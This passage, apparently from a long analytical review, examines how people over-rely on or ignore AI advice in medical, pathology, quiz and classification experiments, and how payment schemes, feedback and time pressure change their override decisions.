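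Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than when they worked alone. They had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction gave no information about whether the patient had the condition, yet they may have taken it to mean that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention to other causes. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

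Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may do more harm here than giving an unnecessary one. A hospital that measured only accuracy would see a partial success and might overlook that the remaining errors were missed treatments.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

Language models can cite sources, which in principle lets people check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the answer before making a final choice.

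Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's advice. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 12.5% of the 736 decisions, so physicians would have scored about 87.5% by accepting all of the model's answers.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64.3% and relative self-reliance (RSR) 64.6%. These add up to well over 100%, so the physicians could tell to some extent when the model was right. But both ratios varied greatly with what the physicians thought of the citations:

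| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR | Model right in these disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 121 of 144 (84%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

For disagreements alone, these rates give a threshold (c) of 0.56 when a citation seemed to support the answer and −0.91 when none did. That difference is nearly six times its standard error if we treat the decisions as independent. Physicians were therefore much more reluctant to override an answer that seemed well sourced, whether or not it was right. Discrimination (d') was 0.34 when a citation seemed to support the answer and 0.99 when none did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

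Chanda and colleagues call this a key safety risk, and in 15 of 23 cases physicians did abandon a right answer for a wrong one that seemed to have support. But it was sensible to give the model's answers more weight when a citation seemed to support them, because those answers were right more often. If physicians had always accepted the model's answer, they would have been right in 121 of the 144 disagreements with apparent support, instead of 101, and in 50 of the 75 without it, instead of 40. They could not have known this, since nobody told them which answers were right.

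The study also can't show that citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The RSR figures are based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test that would pair both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or are merely relevant, or with no passage at all.

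Trials that plant wrong answers from a language model give firmer evidence of harm. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions reduced physicians' accuracy even though the physicians had been trained in AI literacy. Such trials can understate the harm to people who read the wrong answer, because some participants never consult the model. If 70% consult it, as in the trial with 44 physicians described earlier, a 10-point drop in accuracy across the group means a drop of about 14 points among those who did.

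### Better estimates but worse decisions

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that AI advice improved people's estimates but led them to more wrong decisions than right ones. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With the AI, participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image.

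A laboratory often needs to know whether the percentage is high enough for a genetic test to work, and the study set that threshold at 25%. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant moved to the AI's side of the threshold. This corrected 29 estimates that had been on the wrong side, but moved 38 from the correct side to the wrong one. This is compatible with the result for average error, because moving from 24% to 26% barely affects the average error but can reverse the decision.

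Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. The 560 include every case in which the AI was right, so 7% is not the share of wrong advice that participants accepted. Some of the 38 may also be unrelated to the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, will sometimes give one answer above 25% and one below. No group repeated the task without AI, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

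Time pressure did not change how often this happened, with 19 of the 38 cases in each condition. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points when participants were rushed, compared with 19.4 when they were not.

### When people ignore good advice

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini conclude that ignoring good advice is a bigger problem in medicine than following bad advice. They analysed data from over 300 medical professionals who made a diagnosis and then saw advice, which was right about 80% of the time in most of the studies. Campagner and colleagues tested their measures on data from the same clinicians, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

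When the AI's answer differed from theirs, the clinicians switched to it 28% of the time. They gave up roughly one in six of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected only about a third of their wrong answers when it was right. These shares are approximate because the paper's text and table give slightly different pooled values. If the clinicians had switched at random, both shares would have been 28%. They did better than that, but mostly they were reluctant to switch.

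The orthopaedists and the knee radiologists were again at opposite extremes, with the orthopaedists correcting most of their mistakes and the radiologists very few. Cabitza and colleagues suggest training clinicians to trust the AI more where they ignore too much good advice. As with the knee radiologists, such training helps little unless the AI is clearly better than the clinicians or they can recognise when it is right.

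Missed help also exceeded being misled in a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players in nine teams (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Take the Wheel*). On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final decision. A randomly chosen AI answer was right 59.4% of the time. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterwards, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by picking a correct AI answer whenever there was one.

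Teams missed help in 3.9% of the cases where they were wrong and an AI had the right answer, and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they were right and an AI was wrong. That is about 22 decisions with missed help and at most ten where teams were misled, so the difference is suggestive but not strong evidence. Missed help doesn't include cases where teams gave up a wrong answer but chose the wrong AI.

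Both rates are low, probably in part because teams had no answer, or little confidence in the one they had, in about half the cases. In those cases, they took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. They did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and only the other AI was right, failing to take the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

On other questions, the AI systems could answer without asking anyone, but a team could mute one for the rest of the game. Muting a system meant overriding all its later advice unseen, out of general distrust. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Most muting came too late, after the AI had already lost the team points, but teams that muted too early were almost ten questions early on average.

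### Why the studies disagree

In some of these studies, accepting wrong advice appears to be the main problem, while in others it appears to be ignoring right advice. The studies disagree partly because they calculate their rates with different denominators. The table shows the results of three common calculations for the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues.

| Calculation | Accepting wrong advice | Ignoring right advice |
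|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers ÷ all advice of that kind | 61 of 92 (66%) | 67 of 644 (10%) |
| Right answers given up, or corrections missed ÷ chances to do so | 17 of 48 (35%) | 61 of 171 (36%) |
| Right answers given up, or corrections missed ÷ all decisions | 17 of 736 (2%) | 61 of 736 (8%) |

Depending on the calculation, the same decisions can therefore make over-reliance look more than six times as common as under-reliance, equally common, or less than a third as common. The mammography results use the top calculation, the quiz results use the middle one, and the 7% in the pathology study uses the bottom one. The bottom row best shows how these physicians missed right answers. They missed far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, mainly because the model was right in most of the disagreements. The row doesn't measure which mistakes did more harm.

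It probably also matters whether people make their own judgement before seeing the advice. The radiologists in the mammography experiment gave one answer with the suggestion available. The clinicians studied by Cabitza and colleagues and the quiz teams answered before seeing the advice, and both groups failed to take good advice more often than they were misled by bad advice. Kokje and colleagues found the same tendency when they delayed advice until after a first judgement. The mammography result should therefore concern a hospital more if the AI's finding appears as soon as a scan opens than if the AI gives a second opinion.

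Differences in the AI's error rate are harder to interpret. Among the three studies that measured how often people gave up a right answer, the rate was lowest where the AI was wrong most often. It was 35% in the dermatology study, where 12.5% of the advice was wrong, about 16% in the studies by Cabitza and colleagues, where about 20% was wrong, and 1.7% in the quiz, where about 41% was wrong. Missed help follows no such pattern, and the three studies also differ in their tasks, participants and whether people worked in teams, so these results are weak evidence that frequent errors kept people alert. Experiments that vary only the error rate are better evidence.

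Scoring rules can also change how large an effect looks. When Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave radiology residents wrong estimates of cancer risk, the residents still recommended the right management 67.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. The residents may have been more alert, since half their advice was wrong. But a recommendation can be right even if the exact BI-RADS category is wrong. When Dusunceli Atman and colleagues scored BI-RADS ratings, they also grouped categories that lead to similar care, so smaller mistakes counted as right.

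Expertise seems to partly protect people from wrong advice. In the study of withheld predictions, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but the researchers did not test whether this difference was significant. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. The clearest comparison comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there.

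| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

All three groups gave similar ratings without AI, so the differences come from how they responded to the AI rather than how well they read scans. But this table can't show that the very experienced readers judged the advice better, because readers who ignored the AI completely would produce the same result.

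Advice can also do more harm to experts than to less skilled people. Roy and colleagues cite an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which computer-aided detection raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 percentage points among the six most discriminating. In the quiz, some strong teams ignored too much good advice, while some weak teams accepted too much bad advice. This pattern is weak because there were only nine teams, but it would be expected if expertise mainly made people more willing to override advice.

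## Paying people to override correctly

Accepting AI advice usually takes a click, while checking it takes time and effort. Someone who is paid the same whether or not they check may therefore accept advice they could have improved on.

### When accepting pays better

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out the case alone. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one costs a penalty, and working alone also costs effort. The expected returns are:

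accepting = P(AI right) × reward − P(AI wrong) × penalty

working alone = P(human right) × reward − P(human wrong) × penalty − effort cost

The chance of being wrong is 1 minus the chance of being right, so the first line equals P(AI right) × (reward + penalty) − penalty. The second has the same form, less the effort cost. Comparing the two and dividing by (reward + penalty) shows that accepting pays at least as well when

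P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − effort cost ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a claims handler earns £1 for each right decision and loses £1 for each wrong one. Working through a claim alone takes effort the handler values at 40p, and gives the right answer 80% of the time. The handler should therefore accept any advice that is at least 80% − (0.40 ÷ 2) = 60% likely to be right. If the AI is right 65% of the time, accepting its advice earns 30p on average. Working alone earns 60p on average, or 20p after subtracting the effort, so the handler accepts the advice and the employer gets decisions that are 15 percentage points less accurate.

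Raising the reward and the penalty to £5 each moves the cut-off to 76%. If they add up to 50p or less, the cut-off falls to zero and the handler gains by accepting any advice, however bad. A fixed salary may have nearly the same effect. The handler is acting rationally in all of these cases, and accepting is also right for the employer if the time saved is worth more to them than the lost accuracy.

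Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who work alone and get the answer right. To offset the effort exactly, the bonus must equal the effort cost divided by the person's chance of being right. For the claims handler, that is 50p. A larger bonus rewards working alone too much. With a bonus of £1, the handler would earn more by working alone than by accepting advice that is right 95% of the time.

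The model leaves out people like reviewer C, who read the advice and the case together. It also assumes that people know how likely they and the AI are to be right.

### Making checking worthwhile

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar cost-benefit account with difficult mazes. An AI suggested which exit the path led to, and 114 people earned $0.01 for each right answer in one half of the experiment and $0.50 in the other. They accepted wrong advice less often when the reward was higher, though some of the difference may come from people slacking once the reward had dropped to a cent. The analysis of the bonus covers only over-reliance, not needless overrides. Those are less of a worry here than in most tasks, because anyone who traces the path can find out whether the AI is right.

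Making errors easier to see also worked. In another of their experiments, 15 people saw the AI's path change colour where it went through a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. A written list of steps, which takes more effort to follow, worked no better than giving no explanation.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a way to make checking easier without giving people an answer to accept. People judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with help from a fact-checking AI. On the sentences where the fact-checking AI was least confident, showing people only its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped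 more when the verdict was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared in a later round, when people had more practice.

### When correcting takes extra work

Overriding can itself take effort, for example if people have to give a reason or a replacement answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those seven figures were wrong.

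People who had to enter a value marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but a regression with further controls showed no difference. Beck and colleagues present the extra work mainly as a cause of missed errors, although it did not measurably reduce overall accuracy.

That is a little surprising. Since most of the figures were wrong, people who became equally reluctant to correct right and wrong ones should have scored lower. Having to find the right value may have worked as a check, because someone who can't find a better figure has reason to wonder whether the AI's was right. One odd table could also explain much of the result. Its figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of people accepted it.

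The researchers also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it. Another possible reason is that more effort won't help much if a person doesn't know what to look for. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online workers in which performance pay improved quality only in tasks where effort made a difference.

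Attitudes mattered more than the bonus. People who disliked AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they made more needless corrections. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so suspicion was more likely to be right than it would be with a reliable tool. The result is therefore poor evidence that sceptics would do better with such a tool.

### A bonus for working alone

Holstein and colleagues tested their proposal on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer, its confidence and any bonus on offer. They could follow the AI or classify the image themselves on a second screen that no longer showed the AI's answer.

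Ten images were ones where the AI did better than people, ten were ones where people did better, and on the other ten they did about equally well. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes:

- The flat reward paid 6p for every right answer.
- The fixed bonus paid 3p for every right answer and another 3p if the person had chosen to solve the image alone.
- The targeted bonus paid 3p for every right answer and another 6p for solving alone, but only where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

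Each scheme paid at most £1.80, and none had a penalty for wrong answers.

| | Flat reward | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI where it was better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Followed the AI where people were better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Followed the AI where they were equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Right where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Right where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
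| Right where they were equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people follow the AI less, especially on images where they should have followed it. The fixed bonus cut reliance by 44 points where the AI was better and by 7 where people were better. The targeted bonus cut it by 21 and 9 points, respectively. People on the flat reward were already fairly selective, so there was little mistaken reliance to remove.

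### Solving alone is not overriding

These reliance figures count how often people pressed the button to follow the AI. Someone who chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's answer had not overridden the AI, but still collected the bonus if the answer was right. Doing this raised the pay for a right answer from 3p to 6p under the fixed bonus, and tripled it under the targeted bonus when the AI was unsure.

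Many people seem to have noticed this. They chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 17.3% of the time with the flat reward, 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 31.8% with the targeted one. Some of them honestly agreed with the AI, since a person who recognises a dog will say "dog" whatever the AI said. But one participant explained that when they were fairly sure and the AI agreed, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment."

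Accuracy on the images where the AI was better also suggests that the bonus changed which button people pressed much more than what they decided. The way the researchers chose these images implies that the AI was right on all ten. If so, every right answer matched the AI's, and people overrode it in 18.6% of cases with the flat reward, 15.9% with the fixed bonus and 12.9% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues describe the fall in reliance on these images as under-reliance, but people's final answers agreed with the AI slightly more often with either bonus than with the flat reward.

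### Could the accuracy differences be chance?

Overall accuracy was 1.1 points lower with the fixed bonus than with the flat reward, and 1.0 point higher with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, with t statistics of −6.0 and 5.0. (A value beyond about 2 in either direction is usually enough for significance.) They also report that each difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, a difference that small should give

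t ≈ 0.10 × √(60 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.55

which could easily be due to chance. Reaching 6 would take about 7,000 people per group.

The discrepancy probably comes from how the analysis weighted participants. People who completed more images gave more precise results, so it was reasonable to give them more weight. Each person's weight was n ÷ [p(1 − p)], where n is the number of images they completed and p is the share with the outcome being measured. For someone who completed 25 images and got 64% right, the weight is about 109. Sixty such weights add up to about 6,500, so the test seems to have treated the weights as numbers of people.

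The same correction applies to the most promising result, the gain of about 7 points with the targeted bonus where people were better than the AI. That gain was a quarter of a standard deviation, which gives a t of about 1.4, so it could also be due to chance. The drops in reliance where the AI was better were large enough to remain significant.

The weights also distort the overall reliance rates. The paper gives an overall rate of 13.0% for the fixed bonus, which is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of image. An ordinary average can't be lower than every rate it combines, but this one is because the formula gives very large weights to people who almost never followed the AI. The rates in the table come from the same method, so they are also approximate.

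An employer would also care about how much work people finished. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person with the flat reward, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental workload. The experiment shows convincingly that a bonus can change how people work, but it doesn't show that a bonus improves their decisions.

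### Rewards and penalties when the advice is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people could also decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some had advice from a language model that was almost always wrong on these questions.

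In the first two experiments, which had no rewards or penalties, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. Those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3% of the time. The other three experiments paid half the participants $0.10 for each right answer and deducted $0.10 for each wrong one, while "I don't know" had no effect on pay. In the third experiment, people read this rule once and rated their confidence after each answer. The fourth dropped the ratings and repeated the rule at every question, and the fifth also showed the AI's answer automatically.

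| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", third experiment | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know", fourth | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", fifth | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Right answers, third experiment | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Right answers, fourth | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Right answers, fifth | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

"Paid" here means with rewards and penalties; everyone received a small fixed fee.

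Access to the AI cut right answers by more than half in the unpaid groups and nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Rewards and penalties raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments, but they were still right only about half as often as people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of that.

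Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, people who had AI and were paid were right 16% of the time and wrong about 76%, so they lost around 36 cents over the six questions. Saying "I don't know" to everything would have cost them nothing. People without AI lost about 3 cents.

The participants' mistake was probably overestimating the AI. In the third experiment, average confidence among the paid groups was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. Anyone who believed an answer was 74% likely to be right had good reason to give it. Nobody had told participants that the AI was bad at these questions, and several stronger models the researchers tried often answered most of them correctly. Much of this reliance may therefore have been reasonable by the information standard, although nearly all of it was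 over-reliance by outcome.

### Why these experiments cannot show better judgement

Nearly all the advice in these experiments was wrong, so the results can't show whether payment helped people recognise bad answers or just made them more suspicious of every answer.

Payment changed part of people's behavior before they saw any advice. In the fourth experiment, people asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions with payment, instead of 5.3 without it. Not asking is a decision about the AI in general, so it can't reflect doubts about a particular answer. In the fifth experiment, everyone saw the advice, and payment still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so people must also have rejected more of the advice they saw.

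By a rough calculation, the same change could backfire with a better AI. Suppose payment makes people override an extra 10% of all advice, and their own answers are right 27% of the time when they do. With an AI that is right on 80 of 100 questions, they would override two more wrong answers and eight more right ones, gaining about 0.5 right answers and losing about 5.8.

### Higher stakes and accountability

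Raising the stakes can even make people more likely to follow the AI's advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional bone disease in images of block-shaped creatures, first alone and later with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. One group could earn £1.50 and was told that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, needed higher accuracy to earn it, and was told that the disease was life-threatening.

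The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI's advice but was no more accurate, and it accepted significantly more wrong advice. Median relative self-reliance (RSR) was 0.33, compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group, and median relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 0.67, compared with 0.61. Neither difference was statistically significant. In both groups the two medians add up to about 1, as they would if people had chosen at random. The higher stakes seem to have made people defer to the AI more without making them better at choosing when to do so.

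Johnson suggests that people who could not check their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure, possibly because this spread the responsibility. That seems plausible, and would worry a hospital that expects serious consequences to make staff more careful. But the groups were small, and they differed in the size of the bonus, the accuracy required and the seriousness of the disease, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

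Evidence on accountability without payment is more encouraging. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that holding people accountable for accuracy made them less likely to follow an automated recommendation against the evidence. But if an organisation holds people accountable only for the errors they miss, they can protect themselves by overriding more. Accepting the advice becomes safer when staff have to explain every override but no acceptance.

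Whether payment helps probably depends on whether effort can reveal the answer. It reduced over-reliance in mazes, where anyone can trace the path. It did nothing measurable for the emissions tables, where many errors required knowledge that people lacked, and higher stakes may have done harm in the diagnosis task. (Shaw and Nave also tested payment, but combined it with feedback.)

### What each kind of payment buys

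None of these experiments paid people per override or per caught error, but the four reviewers show what such payments would reward. The table shows what each of them, and someone who overrides everything, would earn on the 100 cases at £1 per item.

| Payment | A, always yields | B, yields at random | C, chooses | D, never yields | Overrides everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per right final decision | £80 | £78 | £84 | £76 | £20 |
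| Per override | £0 | £18 | £20 | £36 | £100 |
| Per caught error | £0 | £8 | £12 | £16 | £20 |
| Per caught error, minus £1 per needless override | £0 | −£2 | £4 | −£4 | −£60 |

Paying people for each override encourages them to override more often, and most of those overrides may be needless. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, about two thirds of the money would have rewarded overrides that made decisions worse. If people are paid for each error they catch instead, the person who overrides everything still earns the most, despite getting 80 of the 100 decisions wrong.

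Paying for accuracy ranks the reviewers correctly but gives them little reason to read the cases. A earns £80 without reading any cases, and C earns only £4 more for reading all 100. If reading a case takes effort worth more than 4p to C, C would be better off copying A. This is the effort-cost condition applied to a whole batch.

Paying people by the last row solves that problem. It equals the reviewer's score minus the AI's 80, so it ranks people as accuracy does, but they earn nothing for just agreeing with the AI. An employer can then afford much higher stakes. If each caught error earns £10 and each needless override loses £10, C earns £40 and A earns nothing. Paying £10 for every right decision would create the same difference between them but cost £840 for C alone. Where missed errors do more harm than needless overrides, the two amounts can differ in the same proportion.

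This scheme works only on cases where somebody knows the right answer, and its payments depend partly on luck. If the reviewers judged many new batches of 100 cases at the same rates, C would do better than the AI in about five batches out of six, and B, who decides by coin toss, in about one in four. Many employers would be reluctant to deduct money after a bad batch. But if they paid for the good batches and ignored the bad ones, B would earn an average of about £7 a batch, while A, who does less harm, would earn nothing. Adding up gains and losses over many batches before paying would remove most of B's reward.

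## Giving feedback, training and time to think

The strongest evidence that people can get better at choosing when to override AI advice comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Each participant answered seven reasoning questions that have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some thought. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the ball costs 5 cents.

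Participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked on each question, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the obvious but wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half the questions. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were right 71.0% of the time when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. Having the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. People followed more of its wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less if they did better on a short intelligence test.

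In the other two experiments, everyone could use the chatbot for all but one question. In the second, some of the 485 people had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 people received $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how people responded to the advice when they consulted the chatbot, with d' and c calculated from the rates of each response.

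| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | d' | c | Right answers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 20.2% | 0.62 | 1.14 | 45.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 25.4% | 0.19 | 0.76 | 46.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 27.7% | −0.14 | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 20.0% | 0.31 | 1.00 | 42.4% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% | 1.22 | 0.81 | 64.2% |

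### Why this is not general distrust

In the third experiment, payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people overrode, to 42.3%, while the share of right advice they overrode fell from 12.4% to 7.8%. If people had only become more distrustful of advice in general, both shares would have risen. Had their discrimination stayed at 0.31 while they lowered their threshold enough to reach 42.3%, they would also have overridden about 31% of right advice.

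The rise in d' is nearly six times its standard error if we treat the decisions as independent. The threshold also fell slightly, by about two and a half times its standard error, so people became a little more willing to override. By contrast, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the fuller display raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

### How much of the improvement came from feedback?

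Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't show what either does alone. Payment might account for much of the change, since anyone can check an answer like the price of the ball with a little arithmetic, much as people could check answers in the maze experiment. The first question offers a partial test because nobody had received feedback by then. A difference between the groups on that question would have to come from payment or from knowing that feedback was coming. An experiment with four groups, given payment, feedback, both or neither, would separate the two effects.

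The override rates also cover only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and feedback may have changed that choice. Someone who had been misled twice might stop asking, or might solve the problem first and use the chatbot only as a check. The two groups could then have consulted it on different questions and in different states of mind, even though they were randomly assigned.

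People also got much better at the questions themselves. On the one question they answered without AI, accuracy was 42.4% without payment and feedback and 64.2% with them. As reviewer D showed, someone who is good at the task can have a high d' without weighing the advice at all. As a rough calculation, suppose people keep their own answer on a fixed share of the questions they ask the chatbot about, whatever it answers. A share of about 22% would explain why the first group overrode 12.4% of right advice. With the same share, the second group's greater skill alone would reduce that figure to 7.7%, which is almost exactly the observed result.

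However, the same calculation predicts that people would correct wrong advice only about 5 percentage points more often, and the actual rise was about 19 points. Greater skill may therefore explain the fall in needless overrides, but it leaves most of the rise in corrected errors unexplained. (The calculation assumes that people were as good at the questions they asked about as at the one they answered alone.)

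Accuracy across all the questions, including those on which people didn't consult the chatbot, is less encouraging:

| Third experiment | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article by his business school, Wharton Executive Education, Nave describes a good AI system as "one that helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong." But people who received payment and feedback still scored 19 points lower when the chatbot was set to be wrong than they did without it, compared with 12 points lower for the other group. The first group had more skill to lose, although the difference between the two losses could be due to chance.

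People given payment and feedback scored 63.3% with the chatbot available and 64.2% without it, averaged over right and wrong advice. So a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not help them, even though they had become much better at spotting its errors. They would probably have benefited from a more reliable one.

### What feedback can teach

Feedback can teach people how often the AI errs, where it errs, and how good their own judgement is. These lessons affect the four reviewers differently. If reviewer B learns that the AI is right more often than B is alone, B should accept all the advice, which raises B's score from 78 to 80. The same knowledge would help D, but would hurt C if C also decided to accept everything. To score above 80, a reviewer has to learn where the AI errs.

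That takes longer. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in the first 20 cases. In the earlier loan example, only 60 of 1,000 applicants had seasonal income, and the AI gave wrong advice about half of them. After 100 applications with feedback, a loan officer would have seen about six applicants with seasonal income, with three errors among them and two among the other 94. An attentive officer might suspect a pattern, but could easily miss it or find one that isn't there.

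Shaw and Nave's participants learned something about where the chatbot erred, even though they answered only seven questions. The errors came at random, but the wrong answer was always the obvious one. Someone who had fallen for it once or twice could learn to distrust obvious answers, whether they came from the chatbot or from their own intuition. That would explain why people also improved without AI. It would also mean that the improvement might not carry over to an AI whose mistakes don't resemble a person's first guess.

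What people learn also depends on what the feedback includes. Shaw and Nave told participants only whether their own answer was right. Participants who followed the chatbot therefore learned whether its advice was right, but those who overrode it and got the question wrong couldn't tell, because the advice might have been wrong too. Showing them the correct answer as well would let them judge the advice.

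*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI recommended "over 21" or "under 21" and nobody received feedback. It found no overall sign that people learned as they gained experience. The paper proposes testing feedback about the true answer, about the AI's accuracy, and about both the AI's advice and the person's own first judgement. Such a test would show what people learn from feedback.

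### Feedback without payment

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. Students first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Only some participants were told the right answer after each conversation.

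In the third of their four experiments, they randomly chose which of the 420 participants received feedback. The fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who accepted the advice gave up a right answer they had been almost sure of. The table shows how often people who talked with the adviser accepted the advice on this question.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Wrong advice accepted with feedback | Without feedback |
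|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

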